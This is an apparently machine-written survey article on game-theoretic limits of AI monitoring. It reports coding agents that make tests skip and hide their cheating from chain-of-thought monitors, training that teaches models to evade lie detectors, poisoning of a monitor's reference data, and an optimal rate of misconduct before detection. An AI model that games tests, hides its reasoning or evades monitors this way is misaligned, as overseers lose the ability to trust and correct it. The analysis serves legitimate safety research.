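# Equilibria between AI monitors and systems optimized against them

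## What does it mean to optimize a system against its monitor?

An AI monitor is a person, program or model that reads what an AI system writes or does and decides whether to flag it as misconduct. Developers use monitors because they cannot yet guarantee how their systems will behave. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI agent reviews another's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. Monitoring becomes less dependable when a developer optimizes the system against its monitor, either by training it to draw fewer flags or by keeping whichever version draws the fewest. The resulting system may behave better, or it may behave just as badly in ways the monitor does not catch.

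Suppose a developer gives a half-finished software project to a coding agent, a language model that reads and edits the project's files, and tells it to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are small programs that check whether a piece of code works. The agent can write the missing code, or it can add a few lines that make the test software skip every test. An agent described in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) skipped the tests, after spelling out the plan in its chain of thought. If the developer then has a monitor read the chain of thought, and lowers the agent's reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat, the agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without revealing its plan there. When OpenAI tried this, the agent cheated less, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained.

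### A reward with the monitor in it

The trained system in this example is a policy, which *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (Harris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines as a mapping from prompts to probability distributions over responses. The probability of response y to prompt x is written π(y|x). "The agent cheats" means that the policy puts noticeable probability on responses that cheat.

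Reinforcement learning moves this probability around by trial and score. The policy produces attempts, a scoring rule gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become likelier. With a monitor involved, the reward for one attempt is

R = task reward − λ · F

where F is 1 if the monitor flags the attempt and 0 if it does not, and λ sets the price of a flag. The term λ · F is the monitor penalty.

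Suppose, with invented numbers, that passing the tests earns a reward of 1, λ is 1, honest work passes on 60% of tasks, and cheating passes on all of them. An agent that cheats openly and is flagged nine times in ten averages 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. An honest agent averages 0.6, or 0.5 if the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of its attempts. An agent that hides its cheating and is flagged one time in twenty averages 0.95. The penalty makes honest work better rewarded than open cheating, as the developer wanted, but hidden cheating still has the highest average.

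The agent doesn't have to intend any of this. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained some of their models with an algorithm that generates several responses to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the rest of its group. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard coding task and cheats in all of them. In seven it announces the cheat and scores 0, while in the eighth its reasoning happens to be bland and it scores 1. Training then makes whatever set the eighth attempt apart more likely, and the same thing happens on the next task. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) compares this process to camouflage, which animals evolve under pressure from predators without meaning to.

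Training can reinforce a cheat that evades the monitor only if one turns up among the model's attempts. Cundy and Gleave list the amount of exploration as one of three factors that decided whether their models became honest or evasive. The other two were the detector's accuracy and the strength of a penalty for drifting away from the original model.

### False alarms and misses

A monitor's false alarm rate is the probability that it flags something innocent, and its miss rate is the probability that it passes something it should have flagged. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers to expect both false alarms and misses from a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of customers' agents and can stop a conversation.

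Most monitors produce a score and flag anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave measured this tradeoff for a lie detector that reads a model's internal activations. It caught about 35% of lies at a false alarm rate near zero and 99.8% at a false alarm rate of 25%. Few operators could tolerate the second setting, which flags one truthful answer in four.

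The more activity a monitor reads, the lower its false alarm rate has to be. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had read tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task) in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. A false alarm rate of 1% would have produced 100,000 false alarms for every ten million trajectories. An operator working at this scale usually decides first how many false alarms its reviewers can handle, then gets the lowest miss rate it can within that limit. Most of the formal games also start from a limit on false alarms.

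A monitor's miss rate also depends on the policy it monitors. The 0.2% above applies to the lies in Cundy and Gleave's dataset, and a policy trained against the detector may tell different ones. Optimization pressure is any training or selection that favors versions of the policy that the monitor flags less. It can raise the miss rate even if the monitor stays the same.

### How different do two policies look?

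Any monitor has to rely on some difference between what a well-behaved system would produce and what the monitored system produces. Two standard quantities measure that difference. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the coding agent's monitor sees only whether the agent edited a test file during each task. An honest agent does so in 10% of tasks, because tests are sometimes wrong, while a cheating agent does so in 50%.

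Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. For any monitor that gets a single look, the false alarm rate and the miss rate must add up to at least one minus this distance, or 60%. A monitor that flags every edit reaches this minimum, with a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 50%. Flagging at random gives a total of 100%.

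KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how fast evidence builds up over many looks. For a policy Q compared with a reference P it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(a) · log [Q(a) / P(a)]

summed over the possible outcomes a. With logarithms to base 2, the cheating agent gives 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9), which is about 0.74 bits per task. Each bit doubles the odds in favor of "this is the cheating agent". A monitor that wants odds of roughly a thousand to one needs ten bits, so about 14 tasks on average if the tasks are independent.

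Small departures from honest behavior are disproportionately hard to detect. If the agent edits test files in only 20% of tasks, the total variation distance drops by a factor of four, from 0.4 to 0.1, but the KL divergence drops by a factor of more than eleven, to 0.064 bits. The monitor then needs about 156 tasks to reach the same odds.

Two other properties of KL divergence matter later. First, it is not symmetric. With the honest agent as Q and the 50% cheat as P, it is 0.53 bits instead of 0.74. Second, it is infinite if Q sometimes does something that P never does. If honest agents never switch off the whole test suite, for example, seeing an agent do it once proves that the agent is not honest.

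Developers also use KL divergence in ordinary training that involves no monitor. They subtract β · D(π‖π₀) from the reward, where π₀ is the starting model and β is a chosen weight, to keep the policy from moving too far from π₀. This is the drift penalty in Cundy and Gleave's list.

### Games, equilibrium and commitment

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, set up such a game between an analyst who sets a limit on false alarms and an attacker who tries to raise the miss rate. The game of Harris and colleagues is general-sum, meaning the payoffs need not cancel. The policy collects reward until the monitor stops it, and the monitor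 loses a point for every step it takes to do so.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Cundy and Gleave assigned a payoff of 2 to a lie the detector misses, 1 to the truth, and −1 to a lie it catches. In a small example, the coding agent gets the same payoffs for undetected cheating, honest work, and detected cheating. On each task, the monitor either reads everything closely, which always exposes a cheat and gives the monitor a payoff of −1, or skips the task, which gives it 0 if the agent was honest and −4 if the agent cheated.

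No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the monitor always reads, the agent is honest, and the monitor would then do better not to read. Once it stops reading, the agent again does better by cheating. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, with the monitor reading a third of the tasks and the agent cheating on a quarter of them. At these rates the agent averages 1 per task whether it cheats or not, and the monitor loses an average of 1 per task whether it reads or not.

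The monitor does better if it can commit to a reading rate. Suppose it announces in advance that it will read slightly more than a third of tasks, and then does so. Cheating now earns the agent slightly less than 1 on average, so its best response is to work honestly, and the monitor's loss falls from 1 to about a third. This works only if the monitor keeps reading even though it never finds anything, and if the agent's behavior responds to the announced rate.

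The analyst in Barni and Tondi's forensic game has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the other side does. This makes the game much easier to solve. Neither side has a dominant strategy in the reading game.

### Three kinds of pressure, one player

Game theory assumes a player that picks its best response, and real optimization processes do this to varying degrees. Gradient training on the monitor penalty, as in the eight-attempts example, adjusts the policy in small steps toward whatever scores better. It can move the policy from open cheating to hidden cheating if a series of small improvements in score connects them.

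In selection, the developer trains each model without the monitor, tests it at the end, and discards it if it fails. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this is much safer than training against the monitor. In its example, only 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, one that does what its developers want. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 finished models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer has to train between five and six models, on average, for each one that passes. If the developer puts the test into the training objective instead, the chance stays near 10% under the post's assumption that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbor that passes.

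By the post's own account, the 50% is calculated and the 10% is a guess about the path that training takes. The calculation also assumes favorable inputs. If the base rate is 1% and aligned models pass the test only twice as often as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. One commenter objected that training methods probably succeed or fail together, in which case trying another one helps less. Developers also usually use earlier test scores to decide what to try next, which makes selection somewhat more like training.

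A policy might also evade a monitor knowingly. It could work out from context that it is being monitored, infer what the monitor flags, and change its behavior to avoid detection. This requires no training against that particular monitor, so keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward would not prevent it.

The formal games treat gradient training, selection and knowing evasion as a single opponent. *When should we train against a scheming monitor*, another Alignment Forum post, simplifies in a similar way by treating training as a filter on possible models. At the limits of its illustrative figures, 60% of candidate models scheme in ways the monitor can catch, 10% scheme in ways it cannot catch, and 30% are aligned. A perfect filter that removes only the first group raises the chance of an aligned model from 30% to 75%, and the chance of an uncatchable schemer from 10% to 25%. Actual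 training would not be so clean, since it alters models as well as sorting them.

For trained policies, assuming a perfect opponent is probably cautious, because gradient training may never find the best evasion. If a monitor performs well against a perfect opponent in a zero-sum game, it will do at least as well against a weaker one, provided the game's other assumptions are true. A proof that the monitor loses to a perfect opponent is weaker evidence about practice, since training may not find the winning evasion.

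### How image forensics came to use game theory

Researchers who study forged photographs faced this problem long before anyone trained language models against monitors. *Counter-Forensics* (Böhme and Kirchner, 2012) surveys early work on detecting forgeries and evading detection. When software resizes or rotates a picture, it computes each new pixel from its neighbors, which leaves a periodic pattern that detectors can find. Counter-forensic researchers broke up the pattern with small random shifts and a smoothing filter, and the detector then recognized only about 10 to 20% of the altered images. The smoothing filter also left traces, and other groups were already building detectors for those.

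Attackers have also hidden traces of JPEG compression, which rounds the numbers that encode a picture and leaves gaps in their distribution. After one attack filled these gaps with noise, a leading detector recognized the earlier compression in only 4% of images that had been stored at high quality. Later work disputed that the attack was undetectable, and *Countering Counter-Forensics* (Lai and Böhme, 2011) approached the problem from the analyst's side. Another attack rebuilt the color pattern that a camera sensor leaves and fooled the detector on all 1,000 images, but the forgeries tended to score as more authentic than genuine photographs, which a careful analyst could find suspicious.

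Keeping the detectors secret would not have ended the cycle because, as Böhme and Kirchner point out, evidence in a public court must survive the scrutiny of independent experts, who would learn the method. In game-theoretic terms, the analyst often has to commit first. *Threat models and games for adversarial multimedia forensics* (Barni and Tondi, 2017) later modeled investigations and use in court as separate games.

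Böhme and Kirchner proposed judging an attack by how closely its counterfeits match the distribution of genuine images, rather than by whether it beats a particular detector. They called an attack ε-reliable if the KL divergence between the distributions of genuine and counterfeit images is at most ε. At ε = 0 the distributions are identical, so no detector can use an image to tell whether it is genuine. They acknowledged that the definition is hard to apply because nobody knows the full distribution of genuine photographs. Both sides have to work from approximations, and the contest becomes a "competition for the best image model".

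Barni and Tondi credit this work as an implicit first step toward an equilibrium. Barni (2012) took the first explicit step in *A game theoretic approach to source identification with known statistics*, with a game about whether an image came from a given source. *The Source Identification Game* examined the best performance that any forensic analysis could achieve against an adversary. Barni and Tondi say they turned to game theory to escape a "cat and mouse loop" in which each new method answers only the last one. The forger in these games may alter each item only up to a fixed limit. For the coding agent, the task reward partly sets such a limit, because a cheat disguised so heavily that the tests fail earns no reward.

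## When can a forensic analyst still tell a forgery from the genuine article?

A forger who could change anything would always win, because they could imitate the genuine article exactly. Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, calculated how much a forger must be allowed to alter to escape detection, a threshold they call the security margin. An analyst with enough data catches a forger whose alterations have to stay below the margin, but no amount of data is enough to catch one who can reach it.

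### The source identification game

As an invented example, suppose a camera leaves a faint trace in 30% of the small blocks that make up each photograph, and a forger's editing software leaves the same trace in 10%. An analyst marks each block 1 if the trace is present and 0 if not, which turns a photograph of n blocks into a sequence of n symbols.

The game has two sources, each producing independent symbols with fixed probabilities. The genuine source P produces a 1 with probability 0.30, and the forger's source Q produces a 1 with probability 0.10. The analyst chooses which sequences to accept as genuine, but the decision may depend only on how often each symbol occurs. For sequences of n symbols, the false alarm rate must also be no higher than 2^(−rn), for some constant r > 0. With r = 0.02 and 1,000 symbols, that limit is 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

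The forger takes a sequence from Q and alters it before the analyst sees it. The alteration limit L caps the average change per symbol. If flipping a symbol counts as a change of 1, a limit of 0.05 lets the forger add or remove the trace in up to 5% of the blocks. The payoff is the miss rate, which the forger tries to raise and the analyst tries to lower. Both players know the sources and the limits, and each chooses a strategy without seeing the other's.

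### Why the analyst can ignore the forger's plans

At the equilibrium, the analyst measures the frequencies E in the picture and accepts it as genuine if D(E‖P), the KL divergence of E from the genuine source P, is below r. (The exact threshold is slightly lower, by an amount that vanishes as n grows.) With r = 0.02, the analyst accepts any picture that has the trace in roughly 22.6% to 37.8% of its blocks. The forger brings the altered frequencies as close to P as the limit allows, here by adding the trace to blocks that lack it until 30% of the blocks have it or the forger reaches the limit.

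This rule is the analyst's dominant strategy because of how often genuine photographs show unusual frequencies by chance. A genuine photograph shows frequencies E with a probability of about 2^(−n·D(E‖P)). For a picture with the trace in 25% of its blocks, the divergence is 0.009 bits, so the probability is about 2^(−0.009n). This is more than the permitted 2^(−0.02n), so an analyst who rejected such pictures would break the false alarm limit. At 20%, the divergence is 0.037 bits, and the analyst can reject such pictures while staying within the limit.

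The analyst can also reject together all the cases that are permitted to be rejected individually. A sequence of n zeros and ones has only n + 1 possible frequencies, so adding up their tiny probabilities hardly changes how fast the total shrinks. The equilibrium rule thus rejects everything that any permitted rule could reject. Rejecting more can only lower the miss rate, so no other permitted rule does better against any forger.

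The rule does not depend on Q, so, as Barni and Tondi point out, the analyst needs to know what the genuine source looks like but not the forger's. The analyst also loses nothing by announcing the rule, because the forger would have prepared for it anyway. This is useful in court, where Böhme and Kirchner expected the method to become public.

### The security margin

The forger's pictures start with the trace in about 10% of blocks. At r = 0.02, the forger needs to raise this to only 22.6%, so an alteration limit of about 0.126 is enough. Barni and Tondi call the set of sources that a forger can disguise the indistinguishability region, which depends on P, r and L. If Q lies inside it, the analyst loses because the miss rate does not fall exponentially as the number of blocks per picture grows.

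A smaller r shrinks the region, because it lets the analyst accept a narrower range. At r = 0.001 the range begins at 28.3%, and the forger needs a limit of 0.183. But the analyst then needs 20,000 blocks instead of 1,000 to achieve a false alarm rate of one in a million. As r approaches zero, the accepted range narrows toward 30% and the alteration that the forger needs approaches 0.20. The forger never needs more than that, because changing 20% of the blocks is enough to match the genuine frequency exactly. The security margin in this example is therefore 0.20.

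For sources with more than two symbols, Barni and Tondi show that the margin is the earth mover distance between P and Q. The name comes from picturing the two distributions as different ways of piling up the same amount of earth, and asking for the least work that turns one pile into the other. In symbols,

EMD(Q, P) = min Σ S(i,j) · d(i,j)

where S(i,j) is the share of all symbols that the forger changes from i to j, d(i,j) is the cost of that change, and the minimum runs over every plan that turns Q into P. With two symbols and a cost of 1 per flip, the distance is just the difference between the two rates. Unlike KL divergence, it is the same in both directions whenever a change costs as much one way as the other.

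The choice of distortion measure affects both the margin and the best forgery. Suppose each block has a noise level of 0, 1 or 2. In genuine pictures, 50% of blocks have level 0, 30% have level 1 and 20% have level 2, while the forger's pictures have 20%, 30% and 50%. If every changed block has a distortion of 1, the forger moves 30% of the blocks straight from level 2 to level 0, and the margin is 0.30. If the distortion is the square of the number of levels crossed, that move gives an average distortion of 1.20 per block. The forger does better to move 30% of the blocks from 2 to 1 and another 30% from 1 to 0, which gives a margin of 0.60.

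In image forensics, a limit on the largest change to any one symbol can be more realistic than a limit on the average change, because a single obvious alteration may reveal the forgery. Barni and Tondi extended the analysis to this case. In the noise-level example, a forger who is allowed to shift any block by one level can copy the genuine frequencies exactly.

### How fast the evidence builds up

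Below the margin, the miss rate falls roughly as 2^(−en), where e is the miss exponent. The best e the analyst can achieve, with r close to zero, is the smallest D(E‖Q) among frequencies E within a distance L of the genuine source.

In the camera example, a forger who can alter 5% of the blocks gets a picture accepted only if the software happened to leave the trace in about 25% of all blocks, so that the alterations can supply the rest. If the software leaves the trace in 10% of blocks on average, the formula gives this a probability of about 2^(−0.133n). The probability rises if the forger can alter more blocks, because the software then has to leave the trace in fewer by chance.

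| Alteration limit | Rate the forger needs by luck | Miss exponent (bits per block) | Blocks for a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.222 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 25% | 0.133 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 20% | 0.064 | 207 |
| 0.15 | 15% | 0.018 | about 750 |
| 0.20 or more | 10% (no luck needed) | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column uses only the exponent, so it is a rough guide at these lengths. It still shows that a forger can cause trouble without reaching the margin. Raising the limit from 0.05 to 0.15 multiplies the data the analyst needs by more than seven, and a single small picture may not provide that much.

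Random noise harms detection far less than deliberate alteration of the same size. If a faulty cable flipped each mark with probability 0.20, it would add the trace to 18% of the blocks and remove it from 2%, raising the share with the trace from 10% to 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26%. An analyst can still tell 26% from 30%, although the exponent is only about 0.006 bits per block. A forger who alters 20% of the blocks, only adding traces, reaches 30%, and the analyst can no longer tell the two apart.

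Noise could match the genuine rate here if the cable flipped a quarter of the marks. In an example from Barni and Tondi, no amount of noise would be enough. The forger's source gives ones and zeros equally often, and random flipping doesn't change that, while a deliberate forger can push the proportion toward any target. They use the comparison to separate robustness, which is resistance to accidental damage, from security, which is resistance to an opponent who chooses the damage. A detector that has passed tests on noisy data may therefore have a much smaller margin against a deliberate forger than those tests suggest.

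### When the analyst has only samples

Nobody knows the exact statistics of a real camera. In Barni and Tondi's game with training data, the analyst has to work from a sample of the genuine source and must keep the false alarm rate within the limit whatever that source turns out to be. The best rule combines the picture and the sample into one pool and measures how far each of them lies from the pooled frequencies U:

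h = D(E‖U) + c · D(T‖U)

Here T stands for the frequencies in the sample, and c is the length of the sample divided by the length of the picture. The analyst accepts the picture if h is below r, again with a small correction, and this rule is also dominant.

Uncertainty about the genuine source makes the analyst more lenient. If the sample is as long as the picture and r is 0.02, the lower end of the accepted range drops from 22.6% to about 19.8%, so the forger needs an alteration limit of about 0.10 instead of 0.13. Misses also become more common below the margin, because an unrepresentative sample can help the forger. With a limit of 0.05, the best possible miss exponent falls from 0.133 to about 0.054 bits. The analyst then needs about 240 picture blocks, and as many sample blocks, to do as well as with 100 picture blocks and a known source.

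The security margin nevertheless stays at 0.20. Barni and Tondi proved that using samples changes how fast the errors shrink but not which sources the analyst can ultimately tell apart, provided the sample grows in proportion to the picture. The margin is also the same whether the forger sees the analyst's sample or has a separate one. Keeping the reference data secret therefore doesn't help the analyst in the long run, although it could with short sequences.

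The margin does shrink if the forger can tamper with the sample. Barni and Tondi (2017), in *Adversarial Source Identification Game with Corrupted Training*, considered a forger who slips fakes into it. The analyst knows what share α of the final sample may be fake but not which items are. For two symbols, with genuine rate p and forger's rate q, the margin becomes

|p − q| − α/(1 − α)

In the camera example, suppose the forger adds blocks without the trace until they make up 10% of the sample. The observed rate drops from 30% to 27%. The analyst has to allow for the possibility that all the added blocks carry the trace, in which case the genuine rate would be (0.27 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 19%. To avoid false alarms, the analyst must therefore accept pictures at 19%, and the forger needs to alter only 9% of the blocks instead of 20%. Less than a third of the drop from 30% to 19% comes from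 the shift in the sample itself, and the rest comes from the analyst's caution.

A forger who can choose genuine items and replace them does more harm, reducing the margin to |p − q| − 2α. Replacing 10% of the sample in the camera example brings the observed rate down to 20%. The analyst then cannot rule out that the true rate was 10%, and the margin is gone. The forger's pictures pass without any alteration. If the forger can only add fakes, reaching the same point takes a sample in which one item in six is fake. Barni and Tondi call this share the blinding corruption level. (For replacement their text gives it as |p − q|/4, but their own general formula and their margin both give |p − q|/2, which is the 10% used here.)

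### When the forger alters genuine items too

Some opponents want false alarms as well as misses. An intruder can flood a network monitor with harmless traffic that sets it off, and someone who wants to discredit a camera's fingerprint can plant it in other pictures. In *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018) let the forger alter genuine sequences up to one limit and forged ones up to another. If alteration is measured by a metric, which roughly means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, the outcome depends only on the sum of the two limits. The forger wins once the sum reaches the earth mover distance between the sources.

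In the camera example, a forger could remove the trace from 8% of the blocks in genuine pictures and add it to 12% of the blocks in forgeries. Both kinds of picture would then show it in 22% of blocks. Each alteration alone is well below 0.20. The result is the same if the analyst weighs false alarms against misses instead of fixing a limit on false alarms.

Tondi and colleagues also found a dominant strategy for the forger that doesn't require knowing the sources or the analyst's rule. The forger picks at random how many zeros to turn into ones and how many ones to turn into zeros, with every combination within the limit equally likely, and then picks at random which symbols to change. Because every combination is equally likely, the forger sometimes picks the best one, whereas the faulty cable almost always produces close to the same net shift.

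A blind forger needs to succeed only now and then, because the result concerns exponents. A picture of 1,000 blocks with a limit of 0.20 allows about 15,000 combinations, so any particular one comes up about once in 15,000 attempts. As pictures get longer, that chance shrinks much more slowly than exponentially, so the theory counts it as no loss. "Indistinguishable" in these theorems means that the analyst cannot make both kinds of error shrink exponentially, and a blind forger may still fail nearly every time against an actual analyst.

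### One text or many?

A similar question arose over whether software can recognize text written by AI. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) derives a limit on the performance of every possible detector, measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen machine-written text than to a randomly chosen human-written one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

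The limit follows from the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. The share of machine-written texts that a detector catches can exceed its false alarm rate by at most TV, and adding this up over all false alarm rates gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and AI-generated text is 0.1, no detector can achieve an AUROC above about 0.6. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated that this distance was falling as language models improved, and concluded that detection would get harder.

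*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) replied that a detector can often examine more than one text. For example, someone who suspects that a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the total variation distance between the two possible collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. In the camera example, the distance is 0.20 for one block and about 0.99 for a hundred. The number of samples in the paper's bound grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance between human and machine text for a single sample, so halving TV quadruples the data that a detector needs. The paper also derives a bound for samples that depend on one another.

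Both results are correct. Sadasivan and colleagues' formula also holds for a collection of posts if the distance is measured between whole collections rather than single posts. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls Sadasivan and colleagues' result pessimistic because it leaves out the number and length of the texts. Chakraborty and colleagues' answer depends on some difference remaining in each text, however small.

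The security margin shows when an opponent can remove the difference between forged and genuine samples. In the camera example, a forger with a limit of 0.15 leaves a gap of five percentage points, which an analyst can detect with enough samples. At a limit of 0.20 the gap is zero, and more samples don't help. Collecting more data therefore helps against a writer or model that imitates imperfectly, but not against one that can match the genuine distribution within its limit.

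### What the assumptions leave out

The forensic games assume that symbols are independent, but neighboring pixels, successive words, and an agent's actions within one task depend on each other. This dependence can reduce the evidence, because a hundred actions that all follow from one early decision may give the analyst little more evidence than the decision itself. It can also create evidence, because the genuine source has patterns that a forger must reproduce.

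An analyst who only counts symbols cannot use patterns in their order. If genuine photographs have the trace in clusters, a forger who scatters it evenly over 30% of the blocks passes the frequency test, but an analyst who also counted neighboring pairs would notice. Barni and Tondi restricted the analyst to frequencies because the full game was too hard to solve, and they acknowledge that a forger's changes can introduce patterns that can't be detected from frequencies alone. Tondi and colleagues expect the method to extend to richer statistics, but they left that extension and sources with memory to future work. A margin calculated from frequencies may therefore understate what a better analyst could do.

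The restriction matters less for sources whose blocks really are independent. If a forger takes each block that lacks the trace and adds it with probability 2/9, this changes 20% of the blocks on average and produces a sequence with exactly the genuine statistics, so testing the order of the blocks would not help the analyst.

The third assumption, that there is a single genuine source the analyst knows or can sample, is probably the hardest to meet with text. Schnell (2026) argues in *Who Wrote This?* that no single distribution of human writing exists. A schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist working in a second language all write differently. The analyst must then avoid false alarms on many genuine sources, so the margin shrinks to the distance between the forger and the closest of them. If some genuine cameras left the trace in only 15% of blocks, the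 forger in the example would have to alter 5% of the blocks instead of 20%.

Detectors can mistake genuine writing for forgery when their reference is too narrow, as in a 2023 experiment by Liang and colleagues that Schnell describes. Seven AI-text detectors flagged, on average, 61.3% of 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for a language test. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors relied heavily on how predictable the words were, and people writing in a second language tend to use predictable ones. Jiang and colleagues later built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions exam. These separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no sign of disadvantaging non-native writers. The detectors in the first experiment are old, and the two studies used different essays, but the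 contrast fits the theory that an analyst who can narrow down what counts as genuine gets a larger margin.

### What would count as genuine for a language model?

For a monitor, the genuine source would be the distribution of actions and text that a well-behaved system produces on the same tasks. No developer has this distribution, so a developer needs a substitute. It could use work by human programmers, but an honest model may still write code unlike theirs. It could use the output of a weaker model it trusts, but a more capable model may look unusual merely because it finds better solutions. It could also use the policy's own behavior from before any optimization pressure. That would match the policy's abilities and style more closely, but if the earlier version already cheated sometimes, its records would contain the equivalent of forgeries in the analyst's reference sample. The corrupted-sample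 game suggests that even a small share of these could do serious harm. When honest and dishonest rates differ by 20 percentage points, an opponent who chooses which items to replace can remove the margin by replacing a tenth of the reference data. Accidental contamination would usually do less damage, but an analyst who cannot distinguish it from deliberate contamination has to be equally cautious.

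The alteration limit is whatever discourages disguise, such as the task reward that a coding agent loses if its disguise breaks the code, or the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The theorems assume a fixed limit, but a policy will accept either of these losses if the cheat brings enough reward. The drift penalty also measures KL divergence between whole distributions of responses, while a forger's limit counts changes to individual symbols, so one does not convert directly into the other. The margin for a monitor that reads the chain of thought would depend largely on how much a model can alter its written reasoning and still solve hard problems, which is an empirical question.

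The analogy also holds only if the monitor observes just part of what matters. A forged photograph can have flawless camera traces and still show something that never happened. Similarly, an agent could edit test files as often as an honest agent does while choosing the edits that hide its failures. If it matched honest behavior in every respect, including which edits it made and why they were needed, there would be no misconduct to detect. A monitor that observes more therefore leaves less room for misconduct, because the agent has to match honest behavior in more ways, and each additional match may reduce its reward.

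Finally, the forensic analyst judges a finished item, whereas a monitor can interrupt an agent still at work. A policy that yields 0.018 bits of evidence per action might complete hundreds of actions before the evidence against it becomes strong, and the harm depends on what it gains in the meantime.

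## How much can a policy gain before a monitor that keeps watching stops it?

Harris and colleagues study this question using what they call the sequential detection game. Under their assumptions, a policy that misbehaves in front of a monitor can collect only a finite total reward before the monitor stops it. That total is roughly the reward the policy earns per unit of evidence it reveals, multiplied by the evidence required to trigger an alarm. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the policy loses out whenever it behaves normally, and this assumption often fails.

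### The rules of the game

A developer wants to run a reference policy, a model whose behavior the developer accepts, but a different policy may be running in its place. In each round the policy receives a prompt, gives a response and collects a reward, which can be negative. The monitor reads the response and decides whether the evidence so far is enough to reject the hypothesis that the reference policy is running. If it rejects, the deployment ends and the policy keeps the reward it has collected. The monitor loses a point for every response it lets through.

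The monitor must also limit its false alarm rate to α. If the reference policy is running, the probability that the monitor ever rejects it during the deployment can be at most α.

Unlike the forger in the last section, the policy has no fixed limit on how far it can depart from the genuine source, but the monitor detects larger departures sooner.

Suppose the reference policy takes some forbidden action, such as editing a protected file, in 5% of its responses. A policy gains 1 for each response that includes the forbidden action and loses 0.1 for every other response. The reference policy therefore averages 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.045 per response, and a policy has to take the action in more than about 9.1% of responses for its average to be positive. Let α be 1%.

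### A test that can stop at any moment

The monitor uses the sequential probability ratio test, which compares the reference policy with one specific suspect policy. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, trace the field of sequential testing to Abraham Wald's 1945 paper on the test. Suppose the reference takes the forbidden action in 5% of responses and the suspect takes it in 14.7%. The monitor starts with a ratio of 1 and, after each response, multiplies it by the probability of that response under the suspect divided by its probability under the reference. A forbidden action multiplies the ratio by about 2.9 (14.7% over 5%), and anything else multiplies it by about 0.90 (85.3% over 95%). The monitor rejects when the ratio reaches 1/α, which here is 100.

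This keeps false alarms within the limit however long the monitor watches. When the reference policy is running, the average multiplier is 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 1, so the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who plays only fair games. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching $100. The general result is Ville's inequality.

The time to detection follows from taking logarithms. The logarithm of the ratio starts at 0 and has to reach log(1/α). If the suspect really is the policy π that is running, each response adds D(π‖π_ref) on average, the KL divergence of π from the reference policy. The expected number of responses is therefore about

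log(1/α) / D(π‖π_ref)

Harris and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they measure evidence in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the example, the monitor needs 4.6 nats and each response supplies 0.067, so detection takes about 69 responses. Agrawal and colleagues prove that no test can detect the policy in fewer responses on average if it respects the false alarm limit and is certain to catch the policy eventually.

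The formula slightly underestimates how many responses the monitor needs on average. The ratio moves in jumps, so it usually overshoots 100 somewhat, and the true average in this example is between 69 and 84 responses. Harris and colleagues therefore state their equilibrium for the limit of very small α, where the overshoot stops mattering.

### Reward per unit of evidence

The policy's expected total gain is its average reward per response multiplied by the expected number of responses before the monitor stops it:

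log(1/α) · E[r] / D(π‖π_ref)

The policy cannot change α, so it does best by maximizing the fraction, which is reward per unit of KL divergence. The table gives the result for several rates of misconduct, each against a test built for that rate.

| Share of responses with the forbidden action | Average reward per response | Responses until detection | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 223 | 2.2 |
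| 14.7% | 0.062 | 69 | 4.3 |
| 25% | 0.175 | 20 | 3.6 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A policy that rarely takes the action lasts a long time but gains little, while one that always takes it would in practice last only two responses, since each response multiplies the ratio by 20. The policy gains the most by taking the action at a rate of about 14.7%.

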